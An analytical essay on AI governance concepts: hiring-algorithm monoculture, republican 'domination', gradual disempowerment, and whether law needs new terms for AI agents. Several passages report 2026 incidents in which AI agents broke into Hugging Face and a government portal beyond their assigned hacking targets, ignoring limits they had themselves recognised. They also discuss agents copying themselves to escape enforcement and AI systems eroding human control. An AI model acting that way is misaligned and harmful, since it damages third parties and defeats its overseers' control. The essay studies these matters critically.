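The best evidence about real applicants comes from pymetrics, a company that screened people for employers based on how they played online games. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. For each position, pymetrics trained a model on the game results of at least 50 people already in that job. The model then either recommended an applicant or didn't, and employers probably rejected most of those it didn't recommend.

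Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, compared with 4% of those who applied to ten. The models turned down 41.8% of applications on average. As a rough comparison, independent decisions at that rate would leave about 3% of people without a recommendation after four applications and less than 0.02% after ten.

pymetrics stored each applicant's game results and reused them for 330 days. Although 42 of the models served more than one employer, few applicants were scored by the same model at two employers. So most of the excess seems to come from different models that weighed the same results in similar ways.

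An earlier experiment sent 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large American companies. The share of applicants who got no reply from any company was about what it would be if the companies decided independently. This suggests that a shared supplier makes a difference, though the experiment covered only entry-level jobs and the two sets of data differ in other ways.

Bommasani and colleagues also had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 models. Every applicant got at least 52 recommendations, but people apply for far fewer than 495 jobs. When the simulation covered only jobs that similar applicants had sought, people needed 25 applications to bring their risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. The data don't show who was qualified, so some of these rejections may have been correct.

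Language models have since taken over some of this work, and buying them from different companies may not do much to prevent them from making the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

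They also simulated a job market in which each firm used a language model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. With 20 firms using a variety of models, about 20% of applicants still got no interview. Had the firms chosen independently, the figure would have been 0.3%. But all the firms were filling the same kind of job, and some applicants may have been unsuited to it.

Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, studied where the agreement comes from. They tested ten models in two versions, a *base* version trained only to predict text and a *post-trained* version trained to follow instructions. The models chose between pairs of invented candidates for jobs in 76 occupations. A candidate counted as excluded if at least nine of the ten models preferred the rival more than half the time. If each model's preference were decided by a coin toss, about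 1% of candidates would be excluded. The base models excluded 5.6%, and the post-trained models excluded 17.3%.

Most of that increase seems to reflect models agreeing about who is better qualified, which is partly good news. But the post-trained models excluded 20.1% of the older candidates and 14.5% of the younger ones. Qualifications can't explain this gap, because the researchers gave the same profiles different graduation dates. The models were fairly small and saw short summaries instead of full CVs, so these exact percentages probably don't carry over to real hiring.

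### When the number of jobs is fixed

Hedden and Raghavan think that worries about exclusion are mostly mistaken. The screening example assumes a fixed pass mark, and everyone above it gets through. But if five employers have one vacancy each and six people apply, five will get jobs and one won't, whichever tools the employers use. A shared ranking doesn't leave the second-ranked applicant without a job, since the next employer will hire them.

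Creel cares whether a human ever considers an application. Hedden and Raghavan answer that this is worth little unless it changes who gets the job. Monoculture also had advantages in some of the simulations by Kim and colleagues. When all firms used one model, people who found jobs liked them better, because the top candidates could choose among several offers. People with little time to apply were also at less of a disadvantage. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about twice as likely to find a job under one model, compared with seven times as likely when firms chose at random.

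The argument about fixed vacancies is right, but it doesn't cover every kind of decision. A bank that wrongly refuses someone an account needn't give that account to someone else. If every bank uses the same fraud detector, more people who are honest will have no account. Even when the number of places is fixed, it matters who misses out and why. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a shared algorithm doesn't always treat groups worse than a mixture would. They add that its bias is easier to find and correct, but this is an advantage only if somebody looks for the bias.

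They worry more that a recruiting platform that underrates a woman will stop showing her to employers, and so never get evidence that it was wrong. She is more likely to get a chance if there are several separate systems. In their simulations, a society with one shared pool of information failed more often to discover which of two options was better. Firms might correct some of this themselves, since they waste effort when they all interview the same people. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) examines whether firms' strategic behaviour can make outcomes less uniform.

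### Law that looks at one employer at a time

American guidelines on job discrimination apply to each employer and each job separately. They treat a hiring method as suspect if one group's success rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's and the difference is statistically significant. All five employers in the example could pass this test if the tool wrongly rejected 20% of every group.

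One of the 2,000 people could sue all the employers. Each could truthfully answer that its tool is wrong about one qualified applicant in five, that its human recruiters used to do worse, and that four other employers were free to hire him. No employer alone shut him out. This differs from the problem of many hands because even a better investigation might find nobody at fault.

Bommasani and colleagues give three reasons why regulators are likely to miss cases in which the same people are rejected everywhere. Many of these people may share no trait that discrimination law protects. Employers report anonymous totals, so nobody can follow one applicant from firm to firm. A supplier's market share is also a poor guide to how widespread the problem is, because rival suppliers' models may reject the same people.

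Pooling every employer's data can hide racial disparities in individual positions. Across all pymetrics positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white ones, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths test. But when positions were tested separately, about 11% failed for Black applicants, and a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to those positions. New York City's official guidance on its hiring-algorithm law seems to direct auditors to pool the data. A regulator needs to compare groups within each position and follow individuals across employers, and the supplier has the records for both.

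The lawsuit against Workday shows that a court can hear claims against a company that supplies hiring software to many employers. But the case rests on discrimination law, which doesn't help a man whom every hiring model rejects because of how he plays a game.

Creel's preferred remedy is for each firm to add some randomness to its screening. In the example, suppose each employer ignores the tool for a randomly chosen tenth of the people it rejects. Each of the 2,000 then has a 0.9⁵, or 59%, chance of being rejected by all five, so about 1,180 people remain shut out instead of 2,000. But each employer also has to consider some unqualified people.

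### Who dominates whom

People who can't avoid a shared system are also at the mercy of whoever can change it. Philosophers in the republican tradition, which has nothing to do with the American party, call this *domination*. The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit gave the standard definition in 1996, which Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, applies to algorithms. One party dominates another to the extent that

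- it has the capacity to interfere with the other;
- it can do so at will and with impunity;
- the interference would affect choices that the other is in a position to make.

A landlord who could evict his tenant tomorrow without giving a reason dominates her even if he never evicts her, and she will probably try to please him.

The definition suits AI in one way, because it doesn't require any harm to have happened yet. The words "at will" are more awkward. An argument that a system itself can dominate people would go like this:

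1. Anything that can interfere in people's choices at will and with impunity dominates them.
2. A widely used AI system can interfere in people's choices.
3. The people it affects can't make it answer for this.
4. It interferes at will.
5. So it dominates them.

The first premise follows Pettit's definition, except that he wrote of "someone" and not of anything.

The second is doubtful because Pettit counts an act as interference only if it is a more or less intentional attempt to worsen someone's options. A passenger who happens to take your favourite seat on the train hasn't interfered with you in this sense. A screening tool that misreads a CV seems more like that passenger than like the landlord.

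The third premise is true but proves little, since nobody can make a flood answer for itself either.

Most of the disagreement concerns the fourth. Hamilton reports that Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram reject it because algorithms have no will. They think government by algorithm could reduce domination, since it leaves officials less room to act on their moods. But they say citizens must be able to challenge the algorithm's decisions, or the algorithm may just transmit the will of its makers.

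Hamilton writes that both algorithms and the companies behind them dominate people. A man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window, so that advertisements won't reveal his plans, is adjusting his behaviour to an algorithm much as the tenant adjusts hers to the landlord. But in most of Hamilton's political examples, a company makes the decision. OpenAI, for instance, ended a man's access after he used ChatGPT to create a chatbot candidate for mayor. Hamilton's argument would be almost as strong if we replaced "algorithm" with "owner" throughout.

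The owner meets Pettit's conditions much more easily. A company that screens applicants for 156 employers could change its games or its pass mark tomorrow, and applicants might never know. Its power isn't complete, because its clients may object and discrimination law sets some limits. Monoculture increases that power, because an applicant who could avoid one capricious employer can't avoid a supplier that all the employers use.

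AI agents are a harder case than screening tools because, on functional accounts of agency, they may have something like a will. But domination usually describes a lasting relationship, and any power the agents had over Hugging Face lasted only a few days.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, imagines an AI system far more capable than any human institution, with a limited job such as checking that states keep to a treaty. The system tries to do this job, and people have the legal right to override it. A central bank also knows more than the legislature that oversees it, but legislators can see whether prices are stable and change the bank's instructions if they aren't. Rost argues that people couldn't check the imagined system in this way, so their right to override it might exist only on paper. Republican political theorists usually recommend reforming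 a dominating institution or replacing its officials, but neither helps when the domination comes from the gap in ability.

He considers the charge that his standards, which come from democratic theory, guarantee this result. He replies that they give varied results for existing institutions, with central banks doing fairly well on accountability. That is a good defence of the standards in general, but the verdict on domination still follows almost directly from imagining a system that people can't check. Greater ability doesn't always bring uncontrolled power, since a chess champion in prison may be much cleverer than his guards and still be under their control.

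Rost allows that a very capable system might accept correction because it saw good reasons to. For Pettit, this would be like the case of the kind landlord, since people would depend on the system's continued good will.

For now, the word "tyrant" fits the owner better than the system. It could fit a system that pursued aims of its own and that its owner could no longer correct. People who depend on a system that has no will, and that nobody can correct, are also in danger, but like villagers below a failing dam, they need engineers more than constitutional limits on power.

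### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose influence without becoming subject to a new master. Jan Kulveit and colleagues called this *gradual disempowerment* in 2025. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences.
2. AI systems will become able to do more and more of what these institutions need.
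3. Competition will push firms and governments to use them in place of people.
4. As institutions need people less, people can put less pressure on them, for example by striking or refusing to pay taxes.
5. Losses in one area weaken people's defences in others. Companies that no longer need many workers can still lobby the state, for instance, and AI-made media can shape what voters want.
6. So people could lose most of their influence, perhaps permanently, though nobody seized it and no AI system rebelled.

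Suppose a town lets an AI system plan its bus routes, then its budget, and then its schools, because each earlier step went well. Ten years later the council still votes, but no one at the town hall could draw up a budget without the system. Rost describes three ways in which the mandate of such a system can grow. Legislators hand over more tasks because the system does them well. In a crisis, the system goes beyond its mandate, and people approve this afterwards. The boundaries between tasks are also blurry to begin with. Voters or their representatives may have agreed to every step.

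The first premise may be wrong, because states also look after people whose work they don't need, such as pensioners and people with severe disabilities. Law and conscience seem to influence how states act. Norway, for example, remained a democracy after oil made its government much less dependent on ordinary taxes. A defender of the argument can answer that pensioners vote and have working relatives, and that Norway still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals. No state has yet been able to do without the labour of almost all its people, so no historical case can settle the question.

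Loyal AI agents would not remove the competition that drives the process, even if everyone had one. An agent could warn its user that she was losing influence. But a factory owner's loyal agent might also tell him, correctly, that his rivals will ruin him if he keeps his staff. Agents could help people negotiate rules that limit this competition, though the people who gain from it would have agents too.

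Others will suspect that someone does seize power. If wages disappear and profits grow, the owners of AI companies gain what everyone else loses, and "gradual disempowerment" may just be a polite name for a familiar concentration of wealth and power. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that competition could eventually force the owners, too, to hand their decisions to AI systems. That claim is the most original part of their argument, but it has the least evidence.

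The idea is also hard to disprove, because almost any new use of AI can count as another small step. It would be easier to test if its supporters predicted changes in specific measures, such as the share of national income that goes to wages or the share of public revenue that comes from taxes on wages. A town could run a simpler test by switching its system off for a month and seeing whether the council can still produce a budget.

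## Whether new terms are needed

People who coin terms such as "algorithmic leviathan" and "gradual disempowerment" think older words leave something out. Their critics think courts can deal with AI agents in the vocabulary they already have, as they have dealt with most inventions. New terms also make it uncertain what the law requires until courts settle what the terms cover, which may take years.

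### The analogy trap

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues, who want to treat some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, argue that old words have already led lawmakers astray. They call the problem the *analogy trap*. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Lawmakers deal with a new technology by comparing it to something they already regulate.
2. They have compared AI to products, online platforms, infrastructure such as nuclear plants, and general-purpose technologies such as electricity.
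3. Each comparison brings its own rules and hides whatever those rules leave out.
4. Governments use several comparisons at once, so their rules overlap, conflict and leave gaps.
5. All the comparisons treat AI as an instrument that someone else uses, so they hide any power that AI systems hold themselves.
6. So lawmakers should stop comparing AI to earlier technologies and treat some AI systems as actors.

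Comparing AI systems to platforms or products hides some problems. Suppose a chatbot with fifty million users gives slightly slanted answers about a pension reform. Platform rules let individuals complain that someone has violated their rights, but no single user has much to complain about. Product rules concentrate on the moment a product reaches the market, when the developer has already made the choices that matter.

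It is less clear that using several categories at once is a mistake. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues point to cryptocurrency, which American officials treat as property for tax, as a commodity for one regulator and sometimes as a security. But the law also treats a lorry as property, as a product and as a source of danger, and that isn't considered a mistake. Overlapping categories cause trouble only when they impose incompatible requirements. The paper also calls it incoherent that the United States restricts exports of advanced chips while its domestic safety rules do little about the dangers those chips make possible. That looks like a disagreement about policy, which a better word for AI wouldn't settle.

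Treating AI as an actor is also a comparison, with companies and states, and the paper's remedies draw heavily on the American constitution. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues accept that officials often reason well by analogy, and they say they offer lawyers "a reframing rather than a wholesale replacement".

Their best reply is that some comparisons lead to better questions. A lawmaker who compares an AI system to a toaster will ask whether it is defective, while one who compares it to a company will also ask who can check its power. A new category can also clear up confusion. British courts and regulators tried several labels for cryptoassets before they recognised them as a new form of property. But that was a small addition to property law, and a much smaller change than recognising a fourth actor in society.

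### A-legality

Scott Veitch, a law professor in Hong Kong, argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) that AI is starting to produce harms that existing institutions can't restrain. He thinks this problem is more fundamental than bad comparisons. He builds on his account of "organised irresponsibility" in *The Perfect Storm* (2024), and takes the word *a-legality* from the legal philosopher Hans Lindahl. An a-legal act is one the law can't classify as legal or illegal.

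AI companies copied text and pictures from the internet to train their models. The companies call this lawful and many copyright holders call it theft, but both sides agree that the law applies, so for Veitch the copying isn't a-legal. What the trained systems then do by themselves is a different matter:

1. The law restrains conduct by classifying it as legal or illegal and threatening sanctions against whatever is illegal.
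2. Only legal persons can break the law, and sanctions work only on those who care about them.
3. AI agents aren't legal persons and don't care about sanctions.
4. As agents become independent of the people who built them, what they do is no longer those people's act.
5. So the harm they do is neither legal nor illegal, and neither courts nor governments can restrain it.

Veitch says applying the law to AI agents is like reading a criminal statute to a horse. He thinks dictatorships will do no better than democracies, because the police can't frighten an agent into confessing and it may copy itself elsewhere before they arrive.

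The horse is a poor example for Veitch, because the law deals with horses quite well. It makes the keeper pay for a garden the horse tramples. Veitch's argument therefore depends on the claim that an agent's acts stop being anyone's responsibility, and the events of July 2026 don't support that claim. American hacking law may not apply to OpenAI, because nobody there seems to have intended the break-in at Hugging Face. If so, the legal answer is that the company didn't commit that crime. Many people will find this answer unsatisfying, but it leaves room for a negligence claim.

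Lindahl's concept also fits AI agents badly. He has in mind acts that express a claim about what ought to be allowed, one that existing law can't accommodate. Squatters make such a claim when they say that empty houses belong to whoever needs them, but an agent that copies a price list does not.

The strongest example for Veitch is an agent that runs on a decentralised network, holds its own cryptocurrency and pays for its own computing, with nobody in charge of it. A judge could still declare that the agent had done something unlawful, but nobody would be there to obey the judgment. Courts already face this failure of enforcement with fraudsters who live in countries that won't extradite them. The failure may be very serious, but the word "a-legality" misdescribes it as a failure to classify.

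Veitch considers the objection that the law has changed before, as when England stopped letting husbands rape their wives with impunity. He answers that restraining AI would mean giving up the foundations of a capitalist economy, such as property and individual rights. That seems too strong, since the European Union has brought software under its product liability rules without giving up either. If he were right, coining legal terms would be pointless too. He rejects legal personhood for AI because it would only treat software as something it isn't.

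### Dividing rights and duties among people

Jack Balkin argued in 2015 that robots and AI agents present the law with a question about human beings. When something that isn't human creates a benefit or causes a harm, the law has to decide how to divide the resulting rights and responsibilities among people. He later warned against imagining a little person inside the program with good or bad intentions. His view supports an argument against new terms:

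1. The law works by giving people reasons to behave in one way and not another.
2. A new machine changes what people can do to one another, but it doesn't change whom the law addresses.
3. The law already has many ways to divide rights and duties among people, such as ownership, negligence and insurance.
4. Courts can stretch these to cover new things.
5. So AI may call for new rules, but not for new kinds of legal being.

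In *The Artificial Intelligence of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bryson (2019) writes that the law rests on persuading humans to behave in ways that keep humans secure. She says AI doesn't change this, although it changes nearly everything else about how people live together.

History supports the claim about courts. In 1880 an English court held that the telephone was a "telegraph" under an Act that Parliament had passed before anyone there had heard of telephones. In 1921 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a dentist who had tampered with his electricity meter, because it considered electricity a "good" that one could steal. Two decades earlier, German judges had refused to treat taking electricity as theft because they didn't think it was a "thing", and the German legislature made it a separate offence. Both countries could then punish people for taking electricity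 without deciding what it really was.

The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, a survey by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, gives several reasons why judges stretch old categories: familiar categories are comfortable, extending a law is easier than writing one, and an analogy lets judges decide a case without reopening the argument about what the law is for. But two analogies may lead to opposite conclusions. Artists who sued the makers of image generators called the software a sophisticated collage tool that stores compressed copies of their pictures. Critics of that analogy replied that the software is more like an art inspector who measures every picture in a gallery, and copyright law may not forbid such measuring.

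Stretching old terms can also be unfair. The German judges worried about sending a man to prison under a law whose words didn't cover what he had done, and the same worry applies to a developer whose agent breaks into a computer. Stretching can also be slow. Philip Sales, a judge of the UK Supreme Court, complained in *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and the Law* (2021) that lawyers pay too little attention to how legal doctrine should adapt and how quickly it must.

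Supporters of new terms can also ask which people Balkin has in mind when an agent has no known owner, or when five employers reject the same applicant and none has done anything wrong. Balkin's side can answer that lawmakers should create new duties for people. For instance, they could make it an offence to leave an agent running without an owner, or require the supplier of a hiring tool to follow applicants across employers. This is a strong answer, but lawmakers can hardly assign a duty to prevent a harm that nobody has noticed or described, and sometimes people notice a harm only once it has a name.

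Balkin doesn't object to new phrases as such, since he and Ian Ayres coined "risky agents without intentions". They describe AI agents this way in order to place duties on the people behind them.

### Fifty-five metaphors and four failures

Maas collected 55 analogies for AI and sorted them by whether they describe what AI is (a brain, an alien), how it works (autocomplete, an optimiser), how people relate to it (a tool, a slave), what people use it for (a weapon, an adviser) or its side effects (a pollutant). He argues that analogies shape which inventions get funding, who studies them, which problems reach lawmakers, which remedies lawmakers consider and how courts read the resulting laws.

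Some of these effects are large. In the 1950s, Soviet philosophers rejected comparisons between people and machines on ideological grounds. Soviet scientists came to treat computers as "tools to think with" rather than machines that think, and their Academy of Sciences didn't recognise the label "AI" until 1987. Maas doesn't conclude that people should avoid analogies. In his view, an analogy can't be wrong, only more or less suited to a purpose. This is a little too generous, because an analogy can rest on a factual mistake. If image generators don't store copies of pictures, a lawyer who calls them collage tools gives the court false information.

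Official definitions can also mislead, and they look more neutral than a metaphor. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) compares eleven descriptions of agentic AI with what six developers publish about their systems. Not all eleven are official, since one comes from an academic paper and another from a bank's press release. The paper finds four recurring failures.

| Failure | Example | What Osmond and Jego think it hides |
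|---|---|---|
| Anthropomorphism | a European Commission report describes agents as making "judgment calls" | the developer's decisions about what the software may reach |
| Architectural conflation | Europe's data protection supervisor reserves "agentic AI" for systems that coordinate several agents | a single model with tools can do just as much damage |
| The "levels of autonomy" fallacy | the EU AI Act refers to "varying levels of autonomy" | the change in kind when software lets a model act, see the result and act again |
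| The "learning and memory" myth | guidance from New South Wales describes agents as adapting "continuously through learning" | the model stays fixed, and the scaffold feeds old text back into it |

Mistakes like the one about learning could matter in law. A regulator who thinks an agent keeps learning might demand a new certificate every few months, even though the model hasn't changed, and never ask what data the deployer chose to store. Osmond and Jego want regulators to look at instructions, permissions and barriers instead, because people set these and inspectors can check them.

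The objection to requiring several agents is clearly right, but the other three are overstated. An agent that saves notes can behave differently next month even if its model is the same, so a fresh inspection might be sensible. Autonomy also comes in degrees once a system can act repeatedly. An agent that works alone for a week has more of it than one that asks before each purchase. Osmond and Jego hold that an agent's behaviour stays strictly within its instructions and permissions unless the developer has failed to build adequate barriers. OpenAI's agents went far outside theirs in July. If that counts as a failure of the barriers, the claim is true of every possible incident and doesn't help a regulator predict the next one.

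Their own proposed definition describes agentic AI as "autonomously perceiving context, planning, and executing multi-step actions", though "perceiving" and "planning" are among the words they criticise in other people's definitions. This suggests how hard it is to describe these systems without such words.

### Replacing "agent" with several measurements

Another way to deal with a loose word is to split its meaning into parts. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, points to two papers from the same AI conference. In one, the "agents" are language models that make medical decisions together, while in the other they are programs that learn to play games such as hide-and-seek. In 1995, two researchers in the field had already warned that "agent" might become a "noise term".

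Under Bent's proposal a system has to meet three conditions before anyone calls it an agent. It must change its environment in a lasting and measurable way, pursue goals through several planned steps, and keep track of the state of its surroundings. This excludes both the thermostat and the simple chatbot. Researchers would then rate each agent on

- how sophisticated its dealings with its environment are;
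- learning and adaptation;
- autonomy;
- the complexity of its goals;
- temporal coherence, which concerns how well its behaviour hangs together over time.

Bent calls the result "agenticness", to avoid the philosophical assumptions attached to "agency". The word is ugly, but the caution is sensible because a researcher can measure agenticness without deciding whether software has intentions. Temporal coherence is a useful addition to the scales that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel proposed for regulators, since an agent that pursues one project for days can do things that an agent that loses track of its task can't. In a lawsuit, the ratings might serve as evidence that a developer should have expected trouble, but they wouldn't determine who pays for it.

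### "Going rogue"

After the hacks of 2026, journalists and politicians often said that AI agents had "gone rogue". Fortune (2026) called this language convenient for the companies, because people seem less responsible for what they build if the public thinks the agents act by themselves. It quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who thinks that humanlike wording makes the problem of control even harder. In July Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI governance in Sydney, told Scimex (2026) that the real story behind the "rogue AI" headline was "economics, geopolitics and governance".

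The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, compares the companies to someone who straps a weedwhacker to a dog, hoping it will tidy the garden. If the dog jumps the fence and damages cars, people say it was stupid to attach something dangerous to an animal, not that the dog has gone rogue. Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, makes the point more bluntly in *Scientific American*: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks."

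Both are right to draw attention back to the company, and "rogue" is a poor word for agents that were mostly trying to complete the tasks they had been given. But the plainer descriptions leave out that OpenAI asked its agents to hack practice targets, and nobody asked them to hack Hugging Face. Unlike a dog with a weedwhacker, an agent can write that something is off limits and then do it anyway. If people stop at "it hacks because we asked it to", they may not ask why agents ignore limits they have recognised.

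OpenAI's wording was more restrained than the headlines. When it wrote of the June break-in at Australia's Medicare statistics portal that "our models took actions we did not intend", it accepted that the models were its own. But it still described the models as the ones who acted, and mentioned itself only to deny that it intended their actions. "We ran a test in which our software broke into an Australian government website" would describe the same event and make the company's part much clearer.

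### Experiments on naming

The evidence is mixed on whether words change what people think, though those who argue about words tend to assume they do. Markus Langer and colleagues tested this in 2022 by giving decision-making software different names, including "algorithm", "artificial intelligence" and "computer program". In two studies, with 397 and 622 participants, the name affected how people saw the software's properties, such as its complexity, and how they judged it, such as how much they trusted it.

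In 2024, Nanna Inie and colleagues showed 954 people descriptions of invented AI products, written either in humanlike terms or in plain technical ones. Overall, the humanlike wording didn't make people more likely to trust the products. Its effect seemed to depend on the kind of product and the kind of humanlike wording.

Blame matters more to a court than trust does. In a 2020 study of art made with AI, Ziv Epstein and colleagues found that describing the system as an agent instead of a tool led participants to assign less responsibility to the artist and more to the people who had developed the technology. So humanlike language doesn't always protect a developer, which complicates the view that companies gain from it. Carro and Lagnado found that a user got about half as much blame when a story described the AI as two parts, which suggests that technical language can shift blame too.

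In the best-known experiment on metaphors and policy, Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky asked people in 2011 how a city should respond to rising crime. In one version, 71% favoured tougher enforcement after reading that crime was a "beast", compared with 54% after reading that it was a "virus". The Institute for Law & AI notes that a majority favoured tougher enforcement with either metaphor. A 2014 follow-up by other researchers found no effect of the metaphor.

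Names probably influence people, but not by much and not always in the expected direction. None of these experiments tested judges, who hear both sides and have to give reasons. The experiments are a weak basis for renaming everything, though even a small effect could change the outcome of a close jury trial.

### Three tests for a new term

Philosophers call the deliberate improvement of concepts *conceptual engineering*. They ask what a word means, what people need it for, and whether a different meaning or a different word would serve them better. For example, activists in New York State coined the term "sexual harassment" in 1975 for something that many women had put up with at work and had struggled to complain about. Within two years some American courts were treating it as a form of sex discrimination, which gave women someone to sue. The new term changed what the law could do by making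 the people responsible easier to see.

The example suggests three tests for a new AI term: whether it describes something that older words don't, whether a court or regulator can tell from it what to do, and whether using it obscures anyone's responsibility for what happened. The table applies these tests to six terms.

| Term | Picks out something new? | Tells a court or regulator what to do? | Hides anyone? |
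|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic profile (scores for how an AI system acts) | partly | only once someone adds a rule to the scores | no, but it leaves out the company |
| A-corp (a company that people own and AI runs) | yes | yes: sue the company and seize its assets | possibly the owner, who can take the profits out |
| Moral crumple zone (a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled) | yes | partly: look beyond the nearest human | no, it exposes people |
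| Chartered Autonomous Entity (a proposed legal status for agents with goals of their own) | partly | yes: seize its money or registration | yes, if owners use it to disappear |
| Automatic Authorities (systems that people use to exercise power over others) | partly | partly: ask whether the power is justified | the name can, though the definition doesn't |
| Algorithmic monoculture (many decision-makers relying on one algorithm) | yes | not yet | no, but it names no one either |

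The A-corp and the Chartered Autonomous Entity are the clearest terms for a court to apply, because their inventors designed them as legal devices. They are also the terms most likely to let someone escape liability, unless the people behind the entity remain liable too.

"Automatic Authorities" is a borderline case. Lazar defines these as systems that people use to exercise power, but someone who sees only the name may imagine a machine that governs by itself. A minister could say that "the authority" had refused a benefit, as officials now say that the computer did. The term "agentic profile" doesn't mislead in this way, but it needs an accompanying rule, such as a ban on running a highly autonomous agent without a monitor who can stop it.

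"Moral crumple zone" is a useful term because it describes what happens between people. A judge who knows it has a reason to ask what the safety driver could really have done and what the company expected of her. The term can't replace the law of negligence.

The term "algorithmic monoculture" would do better on the second test if a statute required suppliers of hiring software to track applicants across employers. Lawmakers would be unlikely to think of this duty if their only term were "discrimination".
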